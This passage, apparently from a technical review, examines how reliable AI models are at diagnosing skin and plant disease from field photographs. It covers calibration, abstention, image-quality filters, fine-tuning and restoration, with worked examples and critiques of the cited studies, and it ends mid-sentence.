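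*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compares a skin-disease VLM with other models on 3,333 photographs of ten common conditions. MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med both did worst on type VI skin, scoring 28.10% and 9.80%. The VLM's developers, who ran the comparison, had removed poor-quality images, so bad photographs probably don't explain these results. However, the developers had an interest in showing their rivals' weaknesses, and LLaVA-Med's score is about what random guessing among ten conditions would give.

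Small samples can make a model look fairer than it is. Rikhye and colleagues found no link between skin type and their classifier's errors, but only 63 of their cases had a recorded skin type of V or VI, and 10 of those had patient photographs. The skin type scale adds further uncertainty. Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that researchers have questioned its use as a measure of skin tone.

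The mix of conditions can also distort these comparisons. Frederickson and colleagues point out that melanomas on the palms, soles and nails make up a larger share of melanomas in people with darker skin. Suppose a model detects 50% of melanomas at these sites and 80% of other melanomas, regardless of skin colour. If melanomas at these sites make up 5% of melanomas in one group and 50% in another, the model's sensitivity will be 78.5% in the first and 65% in the second.

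## Confidence, refusal and image-quality checks

A wrong diagnosis does less harm if the model reports low confidence, because the farmer or clinic then knows to take another photograph or ask an expert. A service can also reject a bad photograph before the model diagnoses it. Both safeguards need a score that separates likely errors from likely correct answers, and they leave some people without a diagnosis.

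### What calibration measures

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To test this, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

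*n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in group *b*, and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose a crop model reports 95% confidence for 60 diagnoses and gets 80% of them right, and reports 60% confidence for another 40 and gets 65% of those right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

A model can have a low calibration error and still give confidence scores that do not help anyone decide which diagnoses to check. For example, a service might receive 800 sharp photographs and 200 blurred ones, and its model might be right on 90% of the sharp ones and 50% of the blurred ones, or 82% overall. If the model reported 82% confidence for every photograph, its calibration error would be zero, but the blurred photographs would get the same score as the sharp ones.

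### Where a confidence figure comes from

In CNNs and contrastive VLMs, confidence usually comes from the class scores, which softmax turns into percentages. These percentages depend on the list of labels, so removing a plausible disease raises the percentages for the others even though the photograph is the same. Developers can reduce general overconfidence by adjusting the temperature in the softmax formula until the percentages fit a set of labelled images. But a temperature chosen using sharp photographs may be wrong for blurred ones.

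A generative VLM assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, and these **answer-token probabilities** can serve as a measure of confidence. In a multiple-choice test, researchers compare the probabilities of the option letters. Free text is harder because one disease can have several names, which split its probability. If a model gives 45% to "early blight" and 40% to "Alternaria blight", two names for the same disease, the disease's total probability is 85%, but each name alone has less than 50%.

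Users can also ask for a **stated confidence**. Dolphin and Knowles had three commercial VLMs rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, using the 318 SCIN cases that had passed the dermatologists' quality check. At least one of the dermatologists had listed the same diagnosis in 67% of the cases where Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave a 5, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini. Dolphin and Knowles treat a 5 as 100% confidence and a 4 as 80%, and conclude that the models are overconfident. How overconfident the models appear depends on this conversion, because the ratings don't correspond to fixed percentages.

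More seriously, the ratings barely changed from case to case. Each model's average rating for its first diagnosis was just above 4, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5. The ratings correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' confidence (0.05 to 0.18). A clinic that sent only low-rated cases to a doctor would therefore miss many of the cases that dermatologists found difficult.

Higher ratings went with more matches, but the analysis pooled each model's first, second and third diagnoses. The average rating across all three was only 3.0 to 3.2, so the models rated their later diagnoses lower. The ratings may therefore mostly reflect the order of the list, which the user can already see.

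The last source is **agreement between repeated answers**. A generative VLM chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different replies. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, tested 40 VLMs on medical images with 18 kinds of damage and asked each question ten times to measure confidence. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of replies that chose option *i* out of *K* options, their measure is

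$$C = 1 - S, \qquad S = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

*S* measures how widely the replies are spread. *C* is 1 if all ten replies agree and 0 if they are spread evenly over the options. Liu and colleagues subtract accuracy from the average *C* and treat a positive result as overconfidence. They report that every model stayed overconfident on damaged images and that their overconfidence increased with the damage.

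However, *C* is not the probability that an answer is correct. With four options and replies split 7, 1, 1 and 1, *C* is only 0.32. If the most common answer were right 70% of the time for such splits, the vote share would be perfectly calibrated, but *C* would make the model look underconfident by 38 points. The change in the gap between *C* and accuracy from clean to damaged images is therefore more informative than the size of the gap.

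Across all 40 models, average accuracy was 36.6% on damaged images, 3.0 points below clean images. This is a much smaller loss than the "severe accuracy collapse" the abstract also refers to. Radiologists had removed images in which the damage destroyed the features needed for an answer, so the benchmark does not test whether models recognize when an image is unusable.

### When the answer stays the same but its support weakens

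Damage can reduce the probability behind an answer without changing the answer. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) to measure this. It starts with the gap between a model's confidence and the result:

$$G = \lvert k - p_{\max} \rvert$$

Here *k* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p*<sub>max</sub> is the probability of the chosen option. A right answer at 90% has a gap of 0.10, and a wrong answer at 90% has a gap of 0.90. The score combines the change in this gap, Δ*G*, with the change in the spread of the probabilities, Δ*S*, using the same formula for *S* as above:

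$$\text{RAS} = -\Delta G - [\Delta G]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta G]_+$$

[*x*]<sub>+</sub> means *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The second term adds a penalty when a model's gap widens while its probabilities become more concentrated, as when it becomes confidently wrong. The third term reduces the credit for an improvement if the model also becomes more uncertain.

In an invented example with four options, the model's probabilities are either concentrated (90%, 5%, 3% and 2%) or spread out (55%, 25%, 12% and 8%).

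| Clean photograph | Damaged photograph | Δ*G* | Δ*S* | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 90% | Right at 55% | +0.35 | +0.51 | −0.35 |
| Right at 55% | Wrong at 90% | +0.45 | −0.51 | −0.68 |
| Wrong at 90% | Right at 55% | −0.45 | +0.51 | +0.22 |

In the first row, accuracy does not change at all, although a little more damage could easily tip the model to another answer.

Sui and colleagues tested 13 VLMs on 849 everyday multiple-choice questions, with 19 kinds of image damage at five strengths. When an answer stayed right, its probability fell by an average of only 1.9 points, and the average RAS was −0.02. When a right answer became wrong, the average RAS was −0.71. Damage can therefore weaken an answer without changing it, but most of the measured harm came from answers that changed. The probability may have fallen further on some images, and the questions did not test diagnosis.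 Sui and colleagues also chose questions on which damage tended to change the answers of three small models, so the results don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

RAS requires the correct answer, so it can compare models in a test but cannot check a new photograph from a farmer.

### Why repeated answers can agree on the same error

If a VLM's answers about the same photograph vary, a service can choose the one that agrees best with the rest. Gupta, Mangla and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency in Vision-Language Models for Precision Agriculture*, tested this method on maize photographs that farmers had sent to an advice app. They fine-tuned PaliGemma, a small VLM from Google, on 400 photographs and tested it on 90. The VLM generated several answers for each photograph, a second model turned each answer into a vector, and the program chose the answer with the highest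 average cosine similarity to the others.

Voting among five answers per photograph raised the share of acceptable diagnoses from 82.2% to 87.8%, a gain of five photographs. With 20 answers, the gain was only two. Before the researchers adapted the second model to maize, voting among five or ten answers gave slightly better results than a single answer, but voting among 15 or 20 gave worse ones. The share of acceptable treatment advice rose more, from 27.8% to 43.3%, but most of the advice was still unacceptable.

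All the photographs showed leaf blight, so a model that always gave that answer would name the disease correctly every time. The experiment therefore cannot show that voting helps to tell diseases apart. A language model graded each answer against a reference text for disease, severity and treatment. Its grades also served as the training labels for the adapted voting model.

A majority vote over several answers from the same model corrects errors that vary at random between answers, but not errors caused by the photograph or the model's training, which affect every answer. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, a majority of five is right about 99% of the time. But if a blurred lesion looks like another disease and each answer has only a 20% chance, the majority is right about 6% of the time, and the agreement between answers makes the wrong diagnosis look more trustworthy.

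Challenging the model's answer is no better as a check. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested a VLM on 60 questions from Italian medical exams, with the real image and with a blank one. When the researchers falsely claimed that others agreed on a different answer, the model abandoned 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. When they expressed doubt without giving a reason, the figures were 62.5% and 51.8%. How firmly the model defended an answer was a poor guide to whether it had used an image, and 99 of 100 changes were for the worse.

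### Confidence labels from an expert

Another approach is to train a model on an expert's judgement of confidence. For *AgriChain*, Mahmood, Yu and Anwer (2026) compiled about 11,000 leaf photographs, each with a disease name, an explanation and a confidence label of High, Medium or Low. GPT-4o drafted each explanation after receiving the disease name. An agricultural engineer then corrected the explanations and assigned the confidence labels. Mahmood and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to produce the disease name, explanation and confidence label.

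The paper calls the labels "calibrated" but does not report how often the model's High, Medium and Low answers were right. An expert's label describes how clearly a photograph supports a known diagnosis, whereas calibration concerns the model's own errors, and the model can struggle with a leaf that the engineer finds easy. The image selection also left few uncertain cases to learn from, since software removed blurred pictures and experts excluded those with ambiguous or overlapping symptoms.

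The fine-tuned model identified 73.1% of 1,000 test images, compared with 55.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no training on the collection. Mahmood and colleagues did not train a version on disease names alone, so ordinary fine-tuning could account for much of the improvement they credit to the explanations. The reported F1 scores also conflict. The test set supposedly has about 30 images per class, which should make macro-F1 nearly equal to the average weighted by class size, but the paper reports 46.6 for macro-F1 and 65.5 for the weighted average. Its conclusion gives macro-F1 as 67.6.

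To test the confidence labels, researchers could measure accuracy at each confidence level, separately for sharp and blurred photographs. If answers labelled High were right 90% of the time on sharp photographs but 60% on blurred ones, farmers could not rely on the label for blurred photographs, where they need it most.

### Whether models decline when the evidence disappears

Abstention means declining to diagnose a photograph, and coverage is the share of photographs that receive a diagnosis. Studies should always report coverage alongside accuracy, because a model can raise its accuracy by answering only easy cases. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, excluded cases without a response from the accuracy figures in their hospital dermatology study.

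Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, tested whether VLMs abstain as an image gets worse. They gave each model a list of answers that ended with an option to abstain, and told it to choose that option if it could not answer with confidence. They started only with images that a model had answered correctly and confidently when clean, then added noise or blur in steps until the image was black.

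Only MedGemma had enough such images for a full analysis. On clean retinal photographs, Ovis abstained every time, while LLaVA-Med never abstained but was never confident. The table shows MedGemma's behaviour at the first level of image damage where its share of confident, correct answers was no better than the score for always giving the same answer.

| Images | Damage | Still gave an answer (%) | Gave a wrong answer (%) |
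|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | Blur | 16.0 | 8.6 |
| Retinal photographs | Noise | 64.8 | 37.9 |
| Skin lesions | Blur | 100.0 | 65.0 |
| Skin lesions | Noise | 100.0 | 63.6 |
| Radiology, yes-or-no questions | Blur | 86.7 | 19.5 |
| Radiology, yes-or-no questions | Noise | 84.4 | 17.2 |

MedGemma seems to abstain more readily on blurred retinal images than on damaged skin images. Across all levels of damage, it abstained on only 0.4% of the skin images. When the images were completely black, it diagnosed all 346 cases as actinic keratosis (a precancerous scaly patch), which was the first option on the list.

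Even the caution MedGemma showed on retinal images was unreliable. It abstained on all 256 black images when the option to abstain was last in the list, but on none when Hao and Floresca moved that option to the start or the middle. A test that always listed the option last would therefore have made the model seem safer than it was.

A threshold on the option probabilities would catch only some of the errors. The model was often less confident when it was wrong, but beyond the point shown in the table, 78.5% of its wrong answers on blurred skin images still met the researchers' standard for confidence.

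Instructions can greatly change how often a model abstains. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model abstained in only 12% of cases and usually answered basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the researchers told it to describe the image before deciding, it abstained in 72%. This is promising for such a simple change, but the model must still be willing to diagnose visible lesions under the same instruction. Otherwise, it would just be more reluctant to answer in general.

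A model may detect that an image is missing and still answer the question. In 35 of 60 cases in the Italian exam test, the model's response mentioned that the image was blank, but the model declined to answer in only 4 to 6 of the 60, according to *Conviction Without Evidence*. A service could use a separate program to block such answers. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes one for blank and unrelated images. In one example, a VLM received an unrelated photograph and a question about a chest scan. It reported probable pneumonia and rated the photograph as relevant, but the program withheld the answer. The program also withheld some answers about suitable images.

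### Whether models recognize an unusable photograph

Detecting a blank image is much easier than judging whether a real photograph is good enough. *DrVD-Bench* (2025) tested VLMs on questions about the quality of medical images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70%, GPT-4o 66% and o3 62%, compared with 49% for guessing. The three models scored 80–86% on questions about noise, well above the 42% expected from guessing, but only 40–54% on the other half of the test, below the 55% expected from guessing. Newer models may do better.

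People also find image quality difficult to judge. On another set of questions, in *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025), human experts scored 82.5% and non-experts 62.5%, while guessing would score about 38%.

Direct evidence on patients' own photographs is scarcer. In the SCIN comparison, Dolphin and Knowles told each model to assess image quality before diagnosing, but they did not publish those results. All the photographs had also passed the dermatologists' check, so the study could have measured how often models reject good photographs, but it had no bad ones to test them on.

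A filter built for this purpose has clearer results. *Beyond Blur* (Engel, 2026) used SCIN cases with up to three photographs: a close-up, one at an angle and one from a distance. A small network maps how clearly the fine lines of the skin appear in each photograph, and a simple formula combines the maps into one score for the case. The formula accounts for distance, so very clear skin texture counts against a photograph meant to show the wider area.

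Engel set the filter to accept at least 90% of usable cases. When the three dermatologists disagreed about whether the photographs were usable and the majority decided, the filter rejected only 50 of 100 unusable cases. When all three agreed, it rejected 38 of 45 unusable cases and accepted 94% of usable ones.

Engel argues that many of the apparent errors reflect disagreement among dermatologists. That is plausible, but clinics most need help with borderline photographs. The dermatologists disagreed about usability in 331 of 688 cases (48%), so such photographs were common, and no filter could have matched all of their judgments.

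### What a quality check costs

Suppose the imaginary service with 800 sharp and 200 blurred photographs uses a filter that works fairly well, rejecting 10% of the sharp ones and 75% of the blurred ones.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp photographs diagnosed | 800 | 720 |
| Blurred photographs diagnosed | 200 | 50 |
| Correct diagnoses | 720 + 100 = 820 | 648 + 25 = 673 |
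| Wrong diagnoses | 180 | 97 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 87.4% |
| Coverage | 100% | 77% |

The check raises accuracy by 5.4 points, but 147 fewer people receive a correct diagnosis and 83 fewer receive a wrong one. If the rejected users get no other help, the check is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis does at least 1.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good (147/83).

Retakes can change that result. If all 230 people with rejected photographs sent a sharp replacement, the model would diagnose 207 of them correctly, bringing the total to 880 correct diagnoses. To get back to 820, about 164 of the 230 (71%) would have to send a sharp retake. A message such as "move closer and tap the lesion to focus" may therefore matter as much as the filter. Retakes do not help if the phone cannot focus at close range or the patient has already left the clinic.

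Real filters can reject far more good photographs than this. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) combined several measures of fine detail to detect blur in dermatoscope images. Dermatologists had marked only 18 of the images as poor. One threshold removed 61% of the poor images and 26% of the good ones, and a stricter threshold removed 83% of the poor images and 37% of the good ones. The next table applies these rates and Engel's to the imaginary photographs, treating "blurred" as unusable.

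| Filter | Sharp rejected (%) | Blurred rejected (%) | Coverage (%) | Accuracy (%) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 82.0 | 820 |
| Engel, dermatologists disagreed | 10 | 50 | 82 | 85.1 | 698 |
| Engel, dermatologists agreed | 6 | 84 | 78 | 88.4 | 694 |
| Cino and colleagues, looser | 26 | 61 | 67 | 85.4 | 572 |
| Cino and colleagues, stricter | 37 | 83 | 54 | 87.5 | 472 |

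The stricter blur filter reaches almost the same accuracy as the filter in the worked example but leaves nearly half the users without a diagnosis. A developer who reported only accuracy would make the two filters look equally good.

In 2020, Google's study of a retinal screening system in Thai clinics found that rejected images disrupted care. In a more recent screening study in rural China, only 3% of eyes had ungradable pictures, but that programme used retinal cameras, so a service that relies on patients' phones should expect a higher rate. In 21% of the 688 SCIN cases that Engel used for testing, most of the dermatologists considered the photographs unusable.

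### Photographs that do not settle the diagnosis

Some photographs pass a quality check but contain too little information for a diagnosis. Cino and colleagues trained five CNNs to recognize skin lesions in dermatoscope images and found 823 images that all five got wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, all five would have misclassified no more than about three images. The researchers then showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, 190 of these images and 80 that every model had classified correctly.

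| | Images all five models got right | Images all five models got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' accuracy (%) | 66.2 | 29.6 |
| Agreement between dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.456 | 0.275 |
| Sensitivity for melanoma (%) | 90 | 53 |

Fleiss' kappa is 0 when experts agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. On the difficult images, the dermatologists were usually wrong and often disagreed with each other. They recognized none of the basal cell carcinomas.

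Wrong reference labels probably explain little of this. Cino and colleagues could trace the labels of 254 difficult images, and a laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed 245. The comparison does exaggerate the contrast relative to ordinary practice, because it includes only the images that were hardest and easiest for the models.

The dermatologists flagged only 18 of the 270 images as poor, and the researchers excluded the poor ones when they analysed the difficult group. Accuracy was still only 29.6%, so blur cannot be the main reason for the dermatologists' errors on the remaining images, although the abstract names image quality as a primary cause. Some lesions evidently resemble another disease even in a good photograph.

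In these cases, asking for a sharper picture would waste time, and agreement among several models would give false reassurance. A model should list the possible diagnoses and recommend an examination or biopsy for a patient, or a laboratory test for a plant.

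## What makes models more reliable on field images

Developers can make a diagnostic model more reliable by changing its training images, its weights, the photograph it receives or the information that comes with the photograph. Each change addresses a different cause of error.

### Field images in training

Adding field images to the training set raised every AgriPath model's field score by at least about 50 points, but a small advisory service also needs to know how few it can use. In the 2026 workshop paper *Bridging the Domain Gap in Agricultural Vision*, Aggarwal, Mittal and Kumar fine-tuned CLIP on PlantVillage and then on photographs from two field collections, PlantDoc and FieldPlant. They labelled the diseases with either short phrases containing their names or descriptions of their symptoms. The table gives accuracy in naming the disease.

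| Training | PlantDoc, names (%) | PlantDoc, descriptions (%) | FieldPlant, names (%) | FieldPlant, descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage only | 40.5 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 40.8 |
| PlantVillage, then 4 field photos per class | 61.6 | 63.1 | 43.9 | 81.6 |
| PlantVillage, then 8 field photos per class | 62.5 | 65.5 | 50.3 | 86.9 |
| PlantVillage, then all field photos | 70.0 | 86.1 | 55.6 | 88.5 |
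| All field photos, no PlantVillage | 76.1 | 77.7 | 82.6 | 88.0 |

Combined with descriptions, four training photographs per class raised accuracy by 22 points on PlantDoc and doubled it on FieldPlant. That took only about 110 photographs for PlantDoc's 28 classes and about 100 for FieldPlant's 26. But the training and test photographs came from the same collections, so the model may also have learned features specific to their cameras and backgrounds.

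Adding PlantVillage did not always help. A model trained with disease names and all the field photographs scored 82.6% on FieldPlant without PlantVillage and 55.6% with it. The laboratory images themselves may have caused the drop, or the training settings, which were the same in every run, may have been wrong for that one. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that starting with laboratory images gives markedly better results, but their scores support this only for the models trained with descriptions, and mainly on PlantDoc.

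They also tested the models on 192 phone photographs of tomato and maize plants from Bengaluru. The model trained on PlantVillage with descriptions named the crop correctly in 88.5% of them (22 errors), and the one trained on PlantDoc in 99.5% (one error). This is better evidence that training on field images helps in new places, because no training image came from those sites. However, the task was very easy, because the models did not have to recognize any disease and always answering "tomato" would be right 68% of the time.

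A model could also learn to rely on a farm's soil if a hundred photographs all come from that farm. It makes sense to take them on several farms, with different phones and on different days, and to photograph both healthy and diseased plants on each farm.

### Artificial blur and lighting changes

Augmentation means altering the training images at random while keeping their labels. Software might blur a leaf the first time the model trains on it and darken it the next. Training then looks for the weights *θ* that give the lowest average error over the altered copies:

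$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_t\big[\ell(f_\theta(t(x_i)),\, y_i)\big]$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is a photograph, *y<sub>i</sub>* is its label, *t* is a random alteration, *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the model and *ℓ* is the penalty for a wrong answer. The method needs no new photographs, and it favours clues that remain after the alterations, such as the contrast between a lesion and the leaf in dim light.

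Augmenting training images with blur or colour changes works only while the picture still supports the label. If blur erases every lesion but the label still reads "bacterial spot", the model can lower its training error only by predicting the disease from the crop or the background. If a colour change turns a healthy leaf yellow and the label stays "healthy", the model learns to disregard yellowing even when it is a symptom. Developers should therefore keep the changes weak enough that a plant pathologist could still name the disease, and keep colour changes within the range that real lamps and cameras produce.

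Training on one kind of image damage may not protect against another. Mandal and colleagues' vegetable-disease CNN, trained only on JPEG files, handled compression much better than noise, although the two tests may not have been equally severe. Ramos and colleagues reduced the traces of image processing in a contrastive encoder's output by training it with strong random changes to colour and cropping. This should help when the camera changes, but they did not test it on diseases.

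Developers can make augmentation more realistic by combining faults in the order a phone produces them, so that a darkened picture also gets the noise and motion blur of a photograph taken at dusk.

### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning can overwrite general features that a model needs in the field. Low-rank adaptation limits this by changing only a small part of the model. Much of a transformer consists of matrices that multiply an input vector *x*. The method leaves the original matrix *W* as it is and trains two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*, alongside it:

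$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *d*, where *r*, the rank, is a small number. The developer trains 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*². In CLIP's visual encoder, *d* is 768, so *W* has 589,824 entries. Aggarwal and colleagues chose a rank of 2, which gives *B* and *A* 3,072 entries in total. They added such pairs to three matrices in every attention layer, where patches or words exchange information, and trained about 180,000 of the model's 150 million parameters, or 0.12%. After training, a developer can add *BA* to *W*, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

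A low rank limits what training can change but does not stop a model from learning the wrong cues. The generative VLMs in AgriPath were trained with the same method on laboratory images and still scored below 25 on field images.

Aggarwal and colleagues combined low-rank adaptation with richer text. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the symptom descriptions, at a cost of 1 to 5 dollars per dataset, and a manual check against online sources found about 97% of them correct. During training, the program paired each photograph with a random description of its disease. CLIP's usual training would then treat the other descriptions of that disease in the same batch as wrong. They changed the penalty so that all of them count as right:

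$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j\in S_i}\log\frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{M_{ik}}}$$

*M<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity between photograph *i* and text *j*, *n* is the number of pairs in the batch, and *S<sub>i</sub>* is the set of texts in the batch that describe the disease in photograph *i*. A corresponding penalty applies to the texts.

Descriptions seem to improve accuracy modestly over plain names. When the model was trained on all the field photographs without PlantVillage, they raised accuracy by 1.6 points on PlantDoc and 5.4 on FieldPlant. The gains after PlantVillage training were much larger, at 16 and 33 points, but partly because the version with plain names did so badly.

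#### Whether the gains carry over to damaged images

Imam and colleagues built RobustMedCLIP by adding rank-16 matrices to the visual encoder of BioMedCLIP. They trained it on a tenth of the available clean images and no damaged ones, so its results show how much ordinary fine-tuning protects against faults absent from the training images. The table gives its error relative to CLIP's on the same images, with CLIP's error set to 100.

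| Images (MediMeta-C) | Clean | Average over seven kinds of damage | Worst kind of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 24.3 | 70.1 | 98.7 (impulse noise) |
| Retinal scans | 42.7 | 69.0 | 96.8 (pixelation) |
| Chest X-rays | 62.6 | 78.0 | 91.8 (Gaussian noise) |
| Breast images | 66.7 | 68.2 | 74.9 (contrast) |
| Retinal photographs | 95.0 | 134.1 | 253.6 (impulse noise) |

On blood cell images, fine-tuning raised accuracy over BioMedCLIP by 71 points when the images were clean and by 34 points, about half as much, when they were damaged.

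On retinal photographs, RobustMedCLIP made a third more errors than CLIP. Under impulse noise, its accuracy works out at about 47% on a task with two possible labels. Its accuracy on clean photographs was only about 79%, which a model could reach by giving every eye the more common label. Fine-tuning had therefore taught it little about these images that it could lose under noise. BioMedCLIP's relative error was far worse, at 372.3, but its answers appear not to have depended on the images.

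Training on more clean images would not necessarily make a model reliable on damaged ones. When Imam and colleagues increased the share of training images used from 1% to 10%, errors on damaged images fell sharply for chest X-rays and retinal scans but hardly changed for retinal photographs. They credit low-rank adaptation with much of the improvement in robustness. However, their main comparison does not include a model trained on the same images with ordinary fine-tuning, so the benefit may come simply from training on the task.

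### A language model that settles disagreements

Two classifiers with different designs often make different mistakes, and a third model can be used to choose between their answers. In *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis*, Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues (2026) trained two CNNs on PlantDoc. A small VLM then made the final diagnosis from the photograph, both CNNs' results, and details such as the crop's value and the weather. They tried Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B as the VLM, without training either on the photographs.

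On 252 test photographs, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 68.5% with Gemma, or about 12 more correct diagnoses. On the 105 photographs where the CNNs disagreed, Qwen was right in 8 more cases than the stronger CNN, a difference of 7.6 percentage points.

These gains are small enough that they could be partly due to chance, and a simpler method might do as well. Sapkota and colleagues note that combining several CNNs by a fixed rule, such as averaging their probabilities, typically adds 3 to 8 points on difficult plant-disease benchmarks. A gain of 4.6 points is within that range, so it does not show that the language model's reasoning was necessary.

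When the VLMs rejected both CNNs' answers and gave their own, their accuracy was only 0% to 17.6%. Sapkota and colleagues therefore advise against letting the VLM overrule the CNNs freely. This restriction makes sense for diseases the CNNs have learned. But a VLM that can only choose between their two answers cannot help with a disease that neither CNN knows, which is where a generative model would be most useful.

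Using a VLM also adds little when the CNNs rarely disagree. On two sets of tomato images that a robot took in North Carolina, the CNNs agreed at least 95.9% of the time. Using a VLM lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 99.3% on one set and raised it from 98.3% to 98.9% on the other. These high scores may not hold on other farms. Late blight grew in one field and the other two diseases in another, so a model could separate late blight from the rest by recognizing the field.

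### Restoring the photograph

Image restoration uses a separate network to remove noise or blur before the diagnosis. Developers train the network on clean photographs paired with damaged copies, and it learns to estimate the clean version from the damaged one.

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a restoration network called Restormer could fix the errors VLMs make on noisy images, using everyday multiple-choice questions. They counted only cases where the VLM answered correctly from the clean image, answered wrongly from the noisy one, and could correct its answer when given the clean visual information. Restormer fixed 26 of 46 such errors for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 47 of 67 for Qwen2-VL-7B.

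Those counts leave out any correct answers that restoration may have made wrong, so the net gain in accuracy could be smaller. The researchers also used a version of Restormer made for the same type of noise they had added. A phone picture has usually already gone through noise removal and compression, which leave different faults.

#### How restoration can erase or invent symptoms

A damaged photograph often fits several clean ones. If developers train a network to minimize the average squared difference from the clean photograph, its best output is the average of all the possibilities, weighted by how likely each is:

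$$\hat{x} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$$

Here *y* is the damaged picture and *x* the clean one. Suppose a blurred area could be either healthy leaf, with a brightness of 180, or a dark speck, with a brightness of 60, and it was healthy leaf in 95% of the training photographs that looked like this. The network will output 0.95 × 180 + 0.05 × 60, or 174. A speck that was 120 levels darker than the leaf is now 6 levels darker and practically invisible.

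Networks that generate sharp detail avoid such averages by producing one plausible version of the picture. In this example, they would usually replace a real speck with healthy leaf and occasionally add a speck to a healthy leaf. Training them on sick plants would make them erase fewer real symptoms and invent more false ones, but it would not recover the missing evidence.

Bhutani and colleagues asked about objects and scenes, so their results don't show how large this risk is. Restoration also makes a picture look more informative than it is, so a restored photograph may pass a quality check that the original would fail. A service should run the check on the original and keep that photograph for any expert who reviews the case. A diagnosis that appears only after restoration needs confirmation.

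### Repairing image tokens inside the model

Bhutani and colleagues also repaired the damage inside the VLM. They ran the model on the clean and the damaged version of the same picture and copied some of the clean image tokens into the damaged run:

$$\tilde{h}_i = \begin{cases} h_i^{\text{clean}} & \text{if } i \in S \\ h_i^{\text{damaged}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*S* is the set of replaced tokens, and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of token *i* at a given layer. The rest of the model then ran as usual, and the repair succeeded if the model gave the correct answer again.

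To choose the tokens, they scored each one by how much its repair should raise the probability of the answer *a* that the model had given on the clean image:

$$r_i = \big\langle h_i^{\text{clean}} - h_i^{\text{damaged}},\ \nabla_{h_i^{\text{damaged}}} \log P(a) \big\rangle$$

Each token's score compares the change in the token with the direction in which a change would help most, and is high when the two point the same way. LLaVA has 576 image tokens. Replacing the 15 or so with the highest scores in its visual encoder recovered half as many answers as replacing all of them. Random selection needed about 127 tokens to do the same. A few damaged tokens can therefore cause a wrong answer. In a leaf photograph, these might be the tokens that cover the lesion, though the study included no leaf photographs.

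The repair also has to happen early. Replacing all the image tokens near the start of the language model recovered 92–100% of the answers across seven models, but replacing them at the last layer tested recovered 0–2%. The replacement lost half its effect at around layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA and layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL. The effect fades because the model passes the visual information on to the tokens of the question, after which correcting the image tokens no longer changes the answer.

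A farmer could not use this method, because it requires a clean copy of the photograph. But the results show where in the model an automatic repair would have to act. When Bhutani and colleagues took the tokens from Restormer's output instead of the clean picture, Qwen2-VL recovered 68.7% of the answers at layer 10 and 9.0% at layer 18.

### Models that run without a connection

Many farms and rural clinics have no reliable internet access, so a large model on a distant server is of little use to them. A smaller device can run a VLM if developers reduce the memory it needs. Quantisation does this by storing each weight with fewer bits. In its simplest form, round-to-nearest, a program takes a group of weights, finds the largest in absolute value, and divides the range into equal steps:

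$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

Here *b* is the number of bits and *s* is the step size. If the largest weight is 0.7, four bits give steps of 0.1, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. With eight bits the steps are about 0.0055, and both weights hardly change. A refinement called AWQ runs a few examples through the model to find the weights that multiply the largest inputs, and rounds those more precisely.

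Wagle, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *PlantVLM-Edge*, fine-tuned two VLMs on questions about plant diseases and measured what quantisation cost them. These are the results for the smaller one, Qwen3-VL-2B:

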